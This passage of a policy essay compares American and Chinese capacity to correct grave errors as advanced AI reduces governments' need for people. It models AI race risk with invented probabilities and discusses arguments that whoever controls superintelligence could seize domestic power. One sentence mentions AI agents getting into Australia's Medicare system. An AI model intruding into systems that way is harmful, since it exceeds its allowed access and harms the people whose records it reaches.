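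So China was quicker to reverse this mistake than to detect it, and did very little to make another one less likely. But the American record on Covid shows that a country can be better at correcting mistakes and still suffer more from them. American agencies published death figures every week and voters replaced the president during the pandemic, yet more than 1.1 million Americans died. Even the highest estimate of deaths in China's exit wave is less than half the American toll per person.

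Xi acted because the lockdowns were hurting factories and local budgets and because people were protesting in the streets, not because a court, election or newspaper forced him to. The Chinese correction relied on economic leverage and human cooperation, with almost no formal checks. If AI systems ran the factories and staffed the police, a Chinese leader could keep up a failing policy for much longer.

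Chinese officials have already used software to stop a protest before it started. In June 2022, customers of several rural banks were travelling to Zhengzhou to demand their frozen savings. Officials there turned the customers' Covid health codes red, which barred them from trains and public buildings. After an outcry online, the authorities punished five of the officials. China's leaders can correct local officials this way, but nobody has the same power over the leaders.

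### Local experiments in both countries

Wu thinks the United States and China make AI rules more similarly than the usual contrast between democracy and autocracy suggests. American states, including California and New York, write most AI law. Since 2019, the Chinese government has usually tested technology rules in a few places before applying them nationally. For example, a zone in Shanghai experimented with foreign investment in data centres. In April 2024 the central government lifted its 50% limit on foreign ownership in Shanghai, Beijing, Shenzhen and Hainan, under a licensing system that screens investors.

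This lets China find mistakes on a small scale, because a rule that fails in Shenzhen need not be applied to the rest of the country. Local governments also have different priorities. Shenzhen wants to bring AI products to market quickly, while Beijing cares more about public services and social stability. Wu adds that technology companies in both countries help write the rules and play one jurisdiction off against another, a similarity he describes as a partial convergence.

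The similarity ends when a local government disagrees with the national one. The Party's central leadership can suspend or amend any local experiment. It judges local officials by whether they meet its targets, so they have good reason to find better ways of reaching a target such as zero-Covid and very little reason to say the target is wrong. Chinese local experiments can therefore correct mistakes in how a national policy works. American states can also resist the policy itself, as New York did over AI safety, at least until Congress overrides them.

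### How the American advantage could shrink

As an invented example, suppose that the American system today has a 60% chance of correcting a grave error about AI in time, and the Chinese system a 20% chance. Then suppose that advanced AI lets both governments do without most of their soldiers, officials and taxpayers, and that the chances fall to 15% and 10%. The American lead would shrink from 40 points to 5. The American system would still be more likely to correct the error, but the difference would no longer matter very much.

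The size of the gap matters because the haste of a race makes a grave error more likely. Suppose that without a race each country is equally likely to lead, and the leader has a 30% chance of making a grave error. Suppose also that a race raises America's chance of leading to 70%. The last row of the table shows how high the risk of error can go before the race does more harm than good.

| | While governments need people | After advanced AI |
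|---|---|---|
| American chance of correcting a grave error | 60% | 15% |
| Chinese chance | 20% | 10% |
| Average chance if each country is equally likely to lead | 40% | 12.5% |
| Average chance if America is 70% likely to lead | 48% | 13.5% |
| Risk of grave error at which racing stops helping | 34.6% | 30.3% |

A race is worth running if it adds less than about 4.6 points to the risk of a grave error with the wide gap, or less than about a third of a point with the narrow one. The table counts only uncorrected errors, so someone who thinks an American-led world would be better in other ways, or that China would make more grave errors to begin with, would accept a larger increase in risk.

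The political scientist Ian Bremmer expects an outcome like the one in the second column. In *Can democracy survive AI?* (Oman Observer, 2025), he argues that the early internet favoured open societies because it spread information, but that AI favours whoever holds the most data. He thinks China's rulers could use their data and surveillance to strengthen repression while a few technology companies came to dominate American public life, leaving the two systems "similarly centralised". He thinks this is avoidable if AI that anyone can download and run wins out over a few companies' closed systems.

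Optimists can reply that the two chances need not fall together. If Chinese corrections depend almost entirely on leverage, advanced AI might cut China's chance from 20% to 5%. American corrections also depend on law and on habits, such as presidents obeying the Supreme Court and losing candidates leaving office. If those habits kept the American chance at 45%, the gap would still be 40 points. The habits survived 2025 and 2026 under a president who tested them often, which is some evidence for this. But the government still needed people in those years, so the evidence may not apply once AI can replace the people who hold these habits.

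Optimists also argue that Americans own property independently of the state. Wu points out that private firms develop most American data centres, whereas in China most belong to local governments, state telecommunications companies or large platforms that the Party favours. An American president who wanted that computing power would have to deal with several owners who have lawyers and shareholders. This difference is real and would outlast a good deal of automation, because people can keep their property even if their work is no longer useful. But Wu counts about 50 Chinese companies developing AI models, while a handful of firms dominate the American industry. An American president therefore has fewer companies to win over, and the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic showed how he can punish one that refuses.

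### Whether winning creates the danger

Aschenbrenner wants America to win so that its plural, self-correcting society survives, but Katzke and Futerman reply that winning could destroy that society. Supporters of a race assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. Whoever controlled such a system, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have the same advantage over other Americans. Democracy would then depend on the goodwill and competence of a few people.

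The military premise alone does not support that conclusion. A system that could only find and disable Chinese missiles would upset the nuclear balance, but it would not help a president control Congress or the state governments. Katzke and Futerman have a stronger case because they are writing about superintelligence, which could also watch opponents, plan arrests and run the agencies that carry them out.

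They also need to show that only a few people would control it. The United States could in principle have an overwhelming advantage over China while several officials, including some who answer to Congress, shared control at home. Katzke and Futerman answer that a race would prevent this, because the winner would have to build the system quickly, secretly and without public input. Yet they argue elsewhere that the United States could not hide such a project from China, whose spies could notice its electricity use, its supply chains and the movements of its researchers. If Chinese spies could notice these signs, American reporters and members of Congress probably could too, though they might still know very little about what mattered most, such as whose instructions the system followed. A race makes sharing control harder but not impossible.

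Their argument also applies only if progress is sudden. They say that gradual progress would let rival countries keep up, so nobody would gain a decisive advantage. That would reduce both the danger of a coup by the winner and the reason for racing to superintelligence. They accept that the United States might still want a general lead in technology, which their argument does not oppose. The slower loss of leverage that *Gradual Disempowerment* describes could also happen under such a lead.

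If the argument succeeds, both countries should prefer mutual restraint to victory. Katzke and Futerman illustrate this with payoffs of 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, their argument requires the racer to get 2 and the other country 0. A country that thinks the other will hold back with probability p can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing. Holding back is better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%, so a country needs only a little trust in the other to prefer it.

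But the payoffs depend on what leaders believe about their own institutions. If American leaders are sure that checks and balances would contain the winner, they might value winning alone at 12. They would then do better by racing whatever China did, so trust would not help. Confidence in American self-correction can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, even if it is mistaken. A leader who expects to control the system himself might also want to win for that reason, although his country would be worse off. Katzke and Futerman leave out this possibility because they treat each state as a single actor that wants to survive.

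### Mistakes that fall on foreigners

Most of the people an American-led transition would affect are not Americans. Foreigners cannot vote in federal elections, and the Supreme Court said in 2020 that foreign citizens outside American territory have no rights under the Constitution. They can sue American companies, but judges often send such cases to foreign courts. In 1984, gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. A subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide owned the plant. Victims sued in New York, but in 1986 a federal judge decided that India's courts should hear the case. Union Carbide settled there for $470 million, a small sum for a disaster of that size.

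The Snowden disclosures exposed the National Security Agency's collection of Americans' telephone records and its programmes for collecting foreigners' messages without individual warrants. Congress ended the telephone records collection in 2015, but it renewed the law behind the other programmes in 2018 and 2024. Most of the debate over renewal was about the Americans whose messages those programmes also collected.

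Foreigners did get some protection, because the European Union had leverage. American companies need to move Europeans' personal data to the United States. In 2015 and 2020 the EU's highest court struck down the agreements that allowed this, partly because Europeans had no adequate remedy against American surveillance. In October 2022 President Biden limited the surveillance by executive order and set up a body to hear Europeans' complaints. The order came more than nine years after Snowden's disclosures, and a later president can revoke it. In January 2025 Trump dismissed the three Democratic members of the board that reviews how the arrangement works.

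Some allies also make things that American AI companies cannot do without. The Dutch company ASML is the main maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures most of those chips. Their governments could in theory demand a say in how Americans use AI. So far, though, Washington has made most of the demands, and Wu describes how it persuaded the Netherlands to stop ASML from selling its best machines to China. The allies would also lose their leverage if AI helped American engineers build such machines themselves.

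Most countries have neither a market as large as Europe's nor an indispensable factory. Even Australia, a close ally, could do little more than hold a hearing after AI agents got into its Medicare system. For someone in Kenya or Bangladesh, the chance that American institutions would correct a mistake that harmed her was probably never close to 60%. American reporters are free to publish what happened to her and American voters sometimes care, so she still has some reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, though much less than an American has.
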